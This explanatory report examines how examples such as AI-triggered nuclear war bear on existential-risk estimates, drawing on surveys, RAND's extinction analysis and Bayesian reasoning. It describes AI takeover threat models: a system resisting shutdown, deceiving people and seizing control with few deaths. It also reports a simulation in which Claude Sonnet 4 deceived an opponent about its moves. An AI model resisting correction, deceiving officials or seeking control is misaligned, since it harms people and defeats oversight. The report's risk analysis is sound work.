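# How specific AI dangers bear on estimates of existential risk

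## What is being estimated and what an example can show

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction, or leave humanity permanently unable to recover or to steer its own future. The worry predates modern AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could improve its own intelligence, and in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom analyzed the dangers of such a machine in his book *Superintelligence*, named after the usual term for AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. In 2023 AI experts and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which listed the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The argument reached a much wider public in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. According to the Los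 Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Debates about existential risk from AI often turn to specific examples, and a common one is AI starting a nuclear war. This example supports the case for existential risk only if nuclear war could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Showing that AI could not start a nuclear war would still leave the risk in place if AI could cause an existential catastrophe some other way. Both points also depend on what "existential" means.

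### Extinction, catastrophe and loss of control

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found loose usage on both sides of the debate. Aidan Gomez, who criticises the focus on existential risk, moves freely between "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks". Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who takes the risk seriously, treats "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. Four outcomes need separate names:

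- Extinction: no human beings remain.
- Existential catastrophe: extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to recover or steer its future. Existential risk is the risk of this.
- Catastrophe: an event that kills or harms a large part of humanity but from which recovery is possible.
- Loss of control: a lasting state in which AI systems, not people, determine what happens and people cannot reverse it.

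The philosopher Toby Ord uses "existential risk" in a wide sense that includes permanent collapse and inescapable dystopia as well as extinction. Swoboda and colleagues would rather reserve the term for extinction, since most public discussion is about that. This report uses the wide sense, which has the practical advantage of matching the best-known survey question.

A hypothetical nuclear war that killed three billion people and wrecked industry across the northern hemisphere would be a catastrophe, but not extinction. It would be existential if the survivors could never rebuild, but not if they rebuilt within a few centuries. It would not be loss of control unless AI systems held power afterwards. Someone who says that AI could destroy us through nuclear war may therefore be right about catastrophe and wrong about extinction. How close a real war could come to killing everyone is a factual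 question, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, have examined.

It is equally important that an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense need not kill anyone. For example, AI systems could take lasting control of the economy and of governments without causing any deaths. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described something close to this in September 2026. Although its headline is about extinction, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Proof that some humans would survive any nuclear war would not weaken that warning.

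### Misuse, accident and goals of the system's own

A hazard is a source of possible harm, considered apart from how likely that harm is. Nuclear weapons are one example. A scenario is a described sequence of events that leads from AI systems to a stated harm, and several quite different scenarios can involve the same hazard. In misuse, people use AI to cause harm intentionally. For example, a government might use AI to break into a rival's warning network and fake an attack. In an accident, nobody intends the harm. An AI system that sorts satellite data might report missiles that do not exist, and officers with minutes to decide might believe it. In a third kind of scenario, an AI system might have goals that clash with human interests and provoke a nuclear war because people stand in its way.

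According to Swoboda and colleagues, writers on the subject worry most about AI systems with goals of their own. The reasoning runs in steps:

1. Developers find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so a system may end up with a goal that differs from theirs.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, acquires resources and prevents changes to the goal.
3. A system that improves its own abilities may come to surpass people quickly.
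4. When people notice the mismatch and try to shut the system down, it resists, and by then it is capable enough to win.

Each step of the argument can fail. AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, a reference page from a research project on the future of AI, rates it as the most suggestive argument for extinction risk but "not watertight". The page adds that the burden of proof is high because the destruction of everything is so implausible to begin with.

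The distinction matters in the nuclear case because the survivors of an accidental launch would face radiation, cold and hunger, but the war would be over and they would have no opponent. If a hostile AI system provoked the war, it may still exist afterward and may still have a reason to act against the survivors. The same exchange of missiles could therefore be a catastrophe in one scenario and the first stage of an extinction in the other. Assessing whether nuclear weapons alone could cause extinction covers only the scenarios in which the weapons and their effects are the whole threat.

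### How far total estimates differ

A total estimate, often called p(doom), is a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by any route. Published figures range from well under 1% to nearly 100%, and a good part of that range comes from people answering different questions.

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. It collected answers for its latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The central question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, gives a median answer of 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question,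 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about a tenth of the recipients replied. The organisers suspect they reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record at forecasting, in May and June 2026. It asked them about a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, which is a lower bar than extinction. It also asked for separate answers under two scenarios: slow progress by 2030, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress by then, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

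Other groups have set different thresholds or questioned different people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected judgments from 272 international experts in late 2025, and its definition of catastrophe included outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) asked people who had chosen to attend a talk on the subject almost the same question AI Impacts had used. Individuals also volunteer estimates, as Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, did after Coxon's resignation. *'AI could kill all humans'*, in the Financial Express, notes that this was his personal view and that he considers the risk from today's models low.

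| Who answered | Outcome | Period and condition | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | None stated | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | By 2100, slow AI progress | Median 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | By 2100, rapid AI progress | Median 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
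| Expert panel, 2026 | AI event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | Median 62% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | For example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2025–2030, business as usual | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks | *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* |
| Harvard audience, before the talk | Extinction or severe disempowerment | If AI development goes "unimpeded" | Median between 40% and 60% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
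| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Above 10% | Financial Express |

The expert panel shows most clearly how the definition affects the estimate, because the same people answered both questions. They gave a 62% chance of an AI event causing fifty deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. For an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by the same year, their median estimate was 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress.

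The two medians of 10% in the table measure different things. The researchers' figure includes a future in which AI systems rule and everyone lives, and it has no end date. The panel's figure excludes that future, includes disasters from which humanity recovers, and applies only if AI progress is rapid. Combining the panel's answers into one estimate also requires a probability for each scenario for AI progress. For illustration, if the slow and rapid scenarios each have a 50% probability, the combined estimate is about 6% by 2100.

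Differences in wording cannot explain all of the disagreement. Researchers answered the same question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), yet the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, as Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Estimates also depend on who is asked, as the Harvard audience shows.

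Estimates from named individuals vary even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gathered several in September 2026. The highest was 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. At the other end, Yann LeCun, a founder of modern AI, considered doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Elon Musk's figure is about 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put a "catastrophic outcome" at 10% to 25%. A reporter collected these figures, so they are not answers to a common question, and Axios points out that some people mean extinction by "doom" while others include collapse or loss of control. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records two more figures, which can't sensibly be averaged. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly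 put it at 70% within three years if no regulation or coordinated slowdown comes first. Some people object to stating any such number. Geoffrey Hinton, who has himself offered 10% to 20%, calls these figures wild guesses.

### Necessary and sufficient evidence

Evidence is sufficient for a claim if anyone who accepts the evidence must also accept the claim, and necessary if the claim cannot be supported without it. The newcomer is in effect asking whether a nuclear example is sufficient to establish existential risk, and whether it is necessary to the case for that risk.

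The finding that AI could start a nuclear war is not sufficient to show that AI poses an existential risk, because it leaves open whether such a war would be existential and whether AI makes one appreciably more likely. The finding and good evidence on both points might together be sufficient. The finding is also not necessary, because someone could show that the risk exists equally well with the example of a pathogen or a gradual transfer of power to AI systems.

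A person's argument for existential risk from AI can depend on one example even when the claim itself does not. If someone's only reason is that AI will launch nuclear missiles, showing that AI can't do this defeats their argument, but it does little or nothing to weaken the arguments of people who have other reasons. It therefore helps to ask what else supports an estimate before attacking or defending one example.

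Most evidence supports a conclusion without proving it, and the conclusion can be true even when that evidence is absent. Smoke does not prove there is a fire, and some fires produce hardly any, but a person who smells smoke is right to think a fire more likely. People debating AI often argue over whether an incident proves a danger instead of asking how much it should change their estimate of the risk.

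### Three uses of an example

Someone who brings up AI and nuclear war may be doing one of three things, and each calls for a different reply.

An existence proof is a single worked case showing that something is possible, but not that it is likely. AI Impacts lists several general objections to concern about AI, one of which is that few concrete scenarios seem plausible and realistic. One sound scenario would refute the claim that none exists. Swoboda and colleagues recount a real demonstration from 2022, in which Urbina and colleagues used an AI system built for finding medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some possibly deadlier than the known ones. The Los Angeles Times noted that by September 2026 AI had also helped scientists design new viruses. The 2022 result proved that such a tool could propose dangerous molecules, but it did not show how likely anyone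 was to make and release them, or that extinction is possible.

An example can also be one term in a sum. The speaker lists routes to disaster, gives each a probability and adds them up, counting any overlap only once. Suppose a total estimate of 10% includes half a percentage point for nuclear war. Refuting the nuclear route then lowers the total to 9.5%. The useful objections are about the size of the term, such as why it should be half a point rather than five points or a hundredth of a point.

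An example can also illustrate a claim that rests on other support. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable. The International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he named engineered viruses and cyberattacks, then added that there were "countless other ways it could get rid of us if it wanted to". He worries because people have never before made beings that may soon be smarter than they are. The viruses help a listener picture the danger. If a biologist showed that no virus could kill everyone, the example would fail, but Hinton's reason for worry would be unaffected. A speaker who uses an example this way still has to give the other support for the claim, because the example doesn't provide any.

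Many disagreements come from a mismatch between these uses. For example, a speaker offers nuclear war as an illustration, and a critic shows that people would survive it and concludes that the total estimate should fall to zero. That would follow only if nuclear war were the only scenario included in the estimate. Speakers make the opposite mistake just as often when they show that a scenario is possible and then talk as if it were likely.

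### How far an observation should move an estimate

Bayes' rule is the standard method for changing a probability in the light of new evidence, and it is simplest in terms of odds. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The rule is:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false.

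Suppose someone assigns a 5% probability to the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, then learns of an observation that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Her odds rise from 1:19 to 2:19, so her estimate nearly doubles, to about 9.5% (2/21). An observation half as likely if the claim is true would lower the odds to 1:38, or about 2.6%. To get from 5% to even odds, she would need a likelihood ratio of 19, which a single incident is unlikely to provide.

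An observation that is equally probable whether or not AI will cause an existential catastrophe has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change an estimate of the risk. Kauk's main experiment is nearly an example. He put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and their median answer was 10%. When he asked for the most likely cause, 88% of the answers were loss of control and almost none were misuse. The models were trained on human writing, which includes the published polls, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Models with that training would probably answer near 10% whether or not a catastrophe is coming, so the result should barely change the estimate. Kauk also doubts that the answers are independent judgments.

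The same test applies when a language model, playing a general in a war game, recommends a nuclear strike. A system with dangerous goals might do that, but so might a harmless one that was trained on many novels about generals and is playing the role. If both would recommend the strike about equally often, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the 5% estimate barely changes.

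## Checking whether a danger could end humanity

It is worth asking whether a nuclear war or a pathogen could cause human extinction before asking how likely AI is to start the war or release the pathogen. A hazard that would leave millions of people alive on several continents fails this test, however terrible it is. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 RAND report by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, applied the test to AI.

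### RAND's attempt to refute its own view

Michael Vermeer, the lead author, described the project for general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He admitted that nuclear war and pandemics seemed more real to him than "AI doom". He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They thought people were too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread for AI to wipe out with any tool. They then looked for a scenario that would disprove the hypothesis.

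RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examines whether an AI could kill every human being, leaving aside whether it would try. It does not count the collapse of civilization as extinction. It considers three cases commonly regarded as existential threats: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. Critics object that a capable AI need not keep to those three.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report, which reached a different conclusion for each of three dangers. For nuclear weapons, the team "could find no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". For pathogens, they could not determine whether extinction was likely and could not rule it out. For deliberate heating of the planet with potent greenhouse gases, they found "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our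 hypothesis", though they were unsure what AI would contribute to it.

The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Almost any scenario about future technology has a step that nobody can be sure of, so the hypothesis could remain unrefuted even if AI posed a serious danger. Vermeer does not rely on it much. He concludes that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone, but that it is "not absurd" to say it could. The findings on each hazard are more useful than the result for the hypothesis, because they show what the physical limits are.

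### Nuclear war, step by step

The RAND team gave its imagined AI every advantage by letting it launch all the warheads of the nine nuclear-armed states. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the total at 12,187 in January 2026, including about 9,745 in military stockpiles for potential use. A real war would probably involve far fewer. Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review the subject. Their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), says a country is more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it. The largest war it proposes for future modelling has 2,000 warheads.

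The explosions themselves would kill a minority of humanity. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a peer-reviewed survey of possible causes, draws on work by a team under the climate scientist Lili Xia. In the largest war Xia's team modelled, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each strike cities in seven countries and kill about 360 million people directly. For illustration, scaling that in proportion to 12,187 warheads gives about a billion deaths, or an eighth of the world's population. The true figure could well be lower, since the attacker would hit the largest cities first and later warheads would hit places with fewer people. As Vermeer puts it, people are too plentiful and dispersed for an attacker to target them all with detonations.

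Radioactive fallout would reach further. Explosions at or near the ground throw up debris, and the heavier particles come down within about a day as intensely radioactive local fallout. Finer particles travel around the world and take much longer to settle. *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* (Ranjithkumar, Mayne and colleagues, 2026) models a hypothetical frontline war near the border between Ukraine and Russia. About 40% of the long-lived radioactive material eventually came down in the Southern Hemisphere in the simulation, according to the University of Exeter's *Nuclear war at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*. Distance from the war therefore doesn't guarantee protection from contamination, but radioactive material reaching New Zealand would not necessarily give everyone there a lethal dose. The RAND team concluded that the world does not have enough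 warheads to irradiate all its usable farmland.

Smoke is the larger threat to people far from the targets. Burning cities produce soot, and an intense fire can carry it into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. Rain cannot wash it out there, so it can block sunlight for years, whereas soot lower down falls out within days or weeks. Researchers call the resulting cold and darkness nuclear winter. The climate scientist Joshua Coupe told Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, that temperatures would approach 10°C below normal after two or three years. The world was about 5°C colder than now in the last ice age. Coupe also expected the sunlight reaching the surface to fall by about 75% and global rainfall by about 58%.

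According to Vermeer, an AI that detonated its warheads over the places with the most to burn would still produce less ash than the asteroid that struck Earth 66 million years ago, the leading explanation for the end of the dinosaurs. But a smaller shock might still end humanity. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins give a better reason for confidence: some scholars think groups of humans would survive even an impact of that size, although Toby Ord thinks it would threaten extinction.

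People who survived the cold would face hunger. In the largest war that Xia's team modelled, 150 million tonnes of soot enter the stratosphere, and three to four years later the world's crops yield around 90% fewer calories. By the end of the second year, more than five billion of the 6.7 billion people in the countries studied have no food. The explosions kill another 360 million, which leaves about a billion people alive.

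That remainder could be too high, because the model optimistically has each country share out its food to keep as many people alive as possible, and the count stops before harvests reach their lowest point. The model also leaves out contamination and wrecked infrastructure in the countries at war. The remainder could instead be too low, because all international food trade stops in the model, although some countries would have more to eat than others. Australia fares best because its wheat holds up, and New Zealand also suffers less than most, though both would probably see many refugees arrive. For the number of survivors to fall from a billion to zero, the effects that the model leaves out would have to kill people in these places as well.

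### Where scientists disagree about nuclear winter

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, traces the dispute to the early 1980s, when the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleagues warned that a large nuclear war would darken and freeze the planet. Sagan concluded that even a successful surprise attack might ruin the attacker. Edward Teller, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, replied that there was too much uncertainty to know how a war would change the climate. Large studies later in the decade moderated the most extreme forecasts of freezing but confirmed that a war between the superpowers would have catastrophic effects.

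Scientists now largely agree that a great deal of soot in the stratosphere would cool the world substantially, but they disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would put there. A team under Jon Reisner at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, predicted less soot, less spread and therefore milder consequences than Xia's team did. Reisner told Eos that the effect of a nuclear exchange on climate is still unresolved.

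The historian Ross notes that researchers at universities and civilian agencies tend to find severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. He thinks this is partly because the laboratories stand to benefit from a policy in which the United States could strike first. That is a fair reason to scrutinise their work, but it does not settle how high the smoke from a burning city rises. Both camps could investigate that physical question together, though Ross complains that the laboratories have not been willing to.

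The National Academies committee examined every step from the choice of targets to the effects on society and found that each one adds uncertainty. The uncertainty was greatest about what would burn in modern cities, how fires would spread through rubble and how much soot they would emit, and about how people, markets and governments would respond. The committee did no modelling of its own, did not match its scenarios to outcomes, and left out fallout, as its instructions required. Its report therefore cannot be cited as a finding that nuclear winter is real or that it is a myth.

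The dispute matters enormously for the number of deaths but much less for the question of extinction, because neither position implies that everyone dies. If Reisner is right, most people outside the war zone have a reasonable chance of surviving, and even if Xia is right and billions starve, a large population survives. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also judge that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

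Some doubt remains because researchers may in future pay less attention to the extreme cases that matter most here. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee wanted less focus on extremes and more on the range of possible outcomes. That is sensible advice for governments planning for a plausible war, but an AI that fired every warhead at the most flammable targets would be well outside that range. The committee also notes that the loss of sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough, so the damage may not grow in proportion to the number of warheads. A United Nations panel expects to publish a study of the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

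### Pathogens and greenhouse gases

Natural disease has killed very large shares of populations without ending them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite estimates that the influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's people, and that epidemics brought by Europeans killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. Vermeer goes much further with a hypothetical pathogen that kills 99.99% of humanity. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, the arithmetic is:

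8.2 billion × 0.0001 = 820,000 survivors

He estimates that reviving the species would take at least a few thousand people. Reducing 8.2 billion people to 5,000, for example, would mean killing all but one in every 1.6 million.

The calculation slightly overstates the survivors' chances, because the 820,000 would be scattered. A city of a million would have about a hundred survivors, who would have no power or running water and would need to find each other. But the calculation also assumes that the pathogen reaches everyone, and people would start hiding from it as soon as they understood what it did. The RAND team thought that someone probably could design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality, and that AI could help spread it fast and worldwide. The main obstacle was reaching the communities that would isolate themselves. This is why the team called a pandemic a plausible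 extinction threat but could not call extinction likely.

Other estimates of this danger differ widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins contrast one paper's view that an engineered pathogen is extremely unlikely to cause human extinction with Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 over the coming century, which critics have called too high. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins themselves think disease is most plausible as a cause of extinction when it acts together with something else.

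The RAND team distinguished ordinary warming from deliberate heating. If AI only sped up the warming that carbon dioxide already causes, people would move to wherever they could still live, as far as the poles if necessary. But some greenhouse gases are far more potent than carbon dioxide and persist in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the plastic people make each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for humans. An AI would have to do this on an industrial scale without international monitors noticing.

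The three hazards rank in this order by how well they reach people in remote places. The effects of nuclear war are worst near the targets and in the north, and isolation protects people from a disease that spreads from person to person. Extreme heat would eventually reach even the most remote places. The most useful question about any newly proposed route to extinction is what would happen to the people who are hardest to reach.

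Hazards can also combine. The RAND researchers acknowledged that a capable adversary might use several methods at once, in which case each could be less lethal than it would need to be alone. They added that a small population that survived a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster and might die out later.

### What an AI would need

The RAND team concluded that an AI could not bring about extinction without four capabilities:

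1. It would have to adopt human extinction as an objective.
2. It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launch systems or chemical plants.
3. It would need to persuade or deceive people, so that they helped it and failed to notice its plan in time.
4. It would need to keep running after the people who maintain power stations and computers were gone.

To cause extinction, an AI would have to outlast the people who maintain it, because killing most people would not be enough. It would have to keep finding isolated groups of survivors after society had collapsed. The RAND researchers thought that, at present, the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down before the AI could finish. An AI with capable robots could get around this problem, and the researchers thought the pathogen scenario would require such robots unless people gave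 the AI physical help.

Vermeer still found it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. Companies are trying to make their systems more autonomous, and developers have already observed that AI systems can scheme and deceive.

The claim that AI would need extinction as an objective is the most open to dispute. The RAND researchers held that none of their extinction scenarios could happen by accident. For the greenhouse gas scenario, they reasoned that producing enough gas would require concealing it from people, and that concealment implies intent. But ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins suggest that a system with goals of its own might make large changes to the Earth's environment for some other purpose, and people might die because it was indifferent to their survival.

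RAND's reasoning that AI would need a deliberate objective to end humanity depends on people still being in charge when the danger starts, and able to notice and stop it. If AI systems already ran the factories and the monitoring, they would have no one to hide from, and they could make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect.

### Taking control with few deaths

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise public awareness of such risks, made a related objection soon after RAND published. It argued that those who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. Instead, they show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. An AI could take control the same way and then, if it wanted people dead, kill them by any means and over any length of time. The Observatory concluded that the test of scale should be how much force an AI needs to gain control, which is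 far less than it needs to kill everyone.

Its example was the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. The attack killed 1,150 people, and the 9 million inhabitants of the Netherlands surrendered:

1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013%

The Observatory rounds this to 0.01%. The same share of today's world population would be about a million people. That many deaths would be terrible, but roughly a thousand times as many would still leave seven billion people alive.

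The ratio leaves out most of the causes of the Dutch surrender. Germany had invaded four days earlier, its army already held much of the country, and no ally could drive it back. Germany threatened to bomb Utrecht next, and the Dutch had good reason to believe the threat. Their commander-in-chief, General Winkelman, could order nearly all their forces to stop fighting. Most people could expect to survive occupation, at least in the short run. The bombing of Britain that began later in 1940 killed more than 40,000 civilians, a share of the population over six times the Rotterdam ratio, but Britain did not surrender. It still had a navy, an air force and the sea between it and the German army.

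An AI would have to reproduce these conditions in some form. It would need the means to strike again after the first attack, and people would have to believe that it had them. It would also need someone with the authority to surrender. No one can order the whole world to stop resisting, and the nuclear-armed states would each decide for themselves, so an AI might have to take countries one at a time or work through a government it already controlled. People are also less likely to surrender if they expect to be killed anyway, although an AI could conceal its intentions. Unlike the Dutch facing the German army, people might be able to disable the attacker by cutting the power to its computers, unless the AI had spread widely or they had come to rely on it too heavily.

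The occupation also lasted only five years, and it ended because outside powers defeated Germany. Loss of control has to be lasting, so Rotterdam shows how easily an attacker can gain control but offers little evidence about how to keep it. This difference only partly favours RAND, because if an AI controlled the entire world, no outside power would be left to defeat it. The occupation also supports the Observatory's claim that killing becomes easier once control is in place. The occupiers and their collaborators rounded up more than 100,000 Jewish people in the Netherlands, whom the Nazis then murdered.

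The comparison is weak as a measurement, so the 0.01% figure should not be applied to AI. The argument it illustrates is much stronger. An AI could gain control without any bombing, through deception, hired help or people's growing dependence on it. The Observatory suggests that an AI might manipulate public opinion so well that people would not resist. It has not shown that an AI could do these things, and it concedes that this part is speculative.

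RAND set out to study only extinction, so leaving out loss of control does not undermine its findings about soot and pathogens. The omission matters more for the policy advice Vermeer attached to those findings. He argued against halting AI development because people value its benefits and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He recommended fewer nuclear weapons, limits on potent greenhouse gases, better surveillance for pandemics and investment in AI safety research. Anyone weighing a halt would also want to know the chance that people lose control of AI and never regain it, which RAND did not estimate.

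### Nuclear weapons under the three standards

Nuclear weapons are an unlikely cause of extinction. RAND expected some people to survive even if every warhead in the world were used, and in the harshest famine model discussed above, about a billion people survive, some of them in countries that can still grow food. Someone who thinks an AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons alone has to explain how it would kill these survivors. Uncertainty about fires and fallout is a reason to keep the probability of extinction above zero, but it is not evidence that everyone would die.

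Unrecoverable collapse is harder to judge than extinction because it depends on whether the survivors could rebuild. About a billion people were alive at the start of the nineteenth century, when industry was beginning to spread, so having only that many people would not by itself prevent rebuilding. Survivors would also have books, tools and scrap metal that earlier societies lacked. But they would face damaged ecosystems and oceans that might stay cold for decades after the smoke cleared. The National Academies committee mentions that spreading ice could also reflect sunlight and prolong the cold. It called for research on how quickly ecosystems would recover and did not estimate whether societies would. Permanent collapse from nuclear war alone therefore seems unlikely, though less clearly so than extinction, and anyone who expects it needs to explain why recovery would fail.

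For loss of control, what the AI would lose in a war matters more than whether people would survive it. A full-scale war would destroy power stations, factories and communications that an AI also needs, so an AI seeking control would have good reason to avoid one. Threatening to launch missiles could be more useful to it, as threatening Utrecht was to Germany. An AI that could fire missiles, or convince governments that it could, might win concessions without detonating any. Or a smaller war might weaken governments so much that they handed essential functions to AI systems and could not take them back. RAND's calculations do not rule out either course. Anyone making the case for one of them would have to show how the AI gained that leverage and why people could not later reverse the result.

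## Working out how much danger AI adds

Nuclear war was possible long before AI could contribute to one. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. A similar mistake could end worse even without further AI development. An estimate of the risk from AI should therefore include only the risk AI adds, rather than the whole danger of nuclear war. The added risk is the probability of a harm with AI minus its probability without AI.

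### The formula and a worked case

For one kind of event over a fixed period, the calculation is:

added existential risk = (probability of the event with AI − probability without AI) × probability that the event proves existential

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear war is 1% a year without AI and 1.2% a year with it. The chance of at least one war in 25 years is then:

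- without AI: 1 − 0.99²⁵ = 22.2%
- with AI: 1 − 0.988²⁵ = 26.1%

AI adds just under 4 percentage points to the chance of a nuclear war. If 1% of such wars were existential, AI would add about 0.04 percentage points of existential risk, or roughly 1 chance in 2,600. The total existential risk from nuclear war would be 0.26% with AI and 0.22% without it, so attributing the full 0.26% to AI would overstate its contribution nearly sevenfold.

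The baseline can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2023 the UN's disarmament chief called the risk of nuclear use the highest since the Cold War. *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (Jiji Press, 2026) mentions that the latest review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without a consensus. Today's danger should be compared with the danger in the same world without AI, because a comparison with ten years ago would attribute both developments to AI.

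Anyone who thinks AI raises the annual risk of nuclear war between great powers has to explain how, because the historical record can't show an increase from, say, 1% to 1.2%. If the risk had been 1% a year since 1945, the chance of getting through eighty years without such a war would have been 45%. At 1.2%, it would have been 38%. The peaceful record fits both figures almost equally well, so another eighty years of peace would hardly help to tell them apart. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, a study of AI in simulated nuclear crises, adds that people have only been able to observe crises that ended without nuclear use.

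### Routes from AI to nuclear war

In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin tries to compare the routes. He considers war the biggest threat among the catastrophes that people could cause with advanced AI, and rates its severity as high and its plausibility as moderate. He says his scores come from intuition rather than rigorous analysis, so they can't show whether AI raises the annual risk by a fifth, doubles it or reduces it.

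The US military's command strategy, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, uses AI to digest incoming information and speed up commanders' decisions. One of its five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Even without giving AI the authority to launch weapons, this could lead a hurried commander to accept a false warning, or a list of options that leaves out the cautious one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute, similarly thinks commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. But he also said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI) that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could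 start a war.

The main obstacle is that officials can check a warning against other sensors and what they know of the political situation. AI could even help them do so. A system that recognised false alarms better than the Soviet one did in 1983 would lower the probability of war, making the added risk from this route negative.

**Deception of officials.** A person or an AI system might forge an intercepted order, a recording or sensor data to convince a government that an attack was coming. The evidence that AI would try this is indirect. In Payne's simulation, each side announced a move and then privately chose its actual move, which could differ. Once a crisis had reached the middle rungs of the escalation ladder, Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, chose something more aggressive than it had announced 70% of the time. It was deceiving another language model in a game, which is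 far easier than deceiving a general staff. A real forgery would have to agree with every other source the officials consulted and withstand scrutiny until they launched missiles. It would have the best chance in a crisis, when officials already expected the worst.

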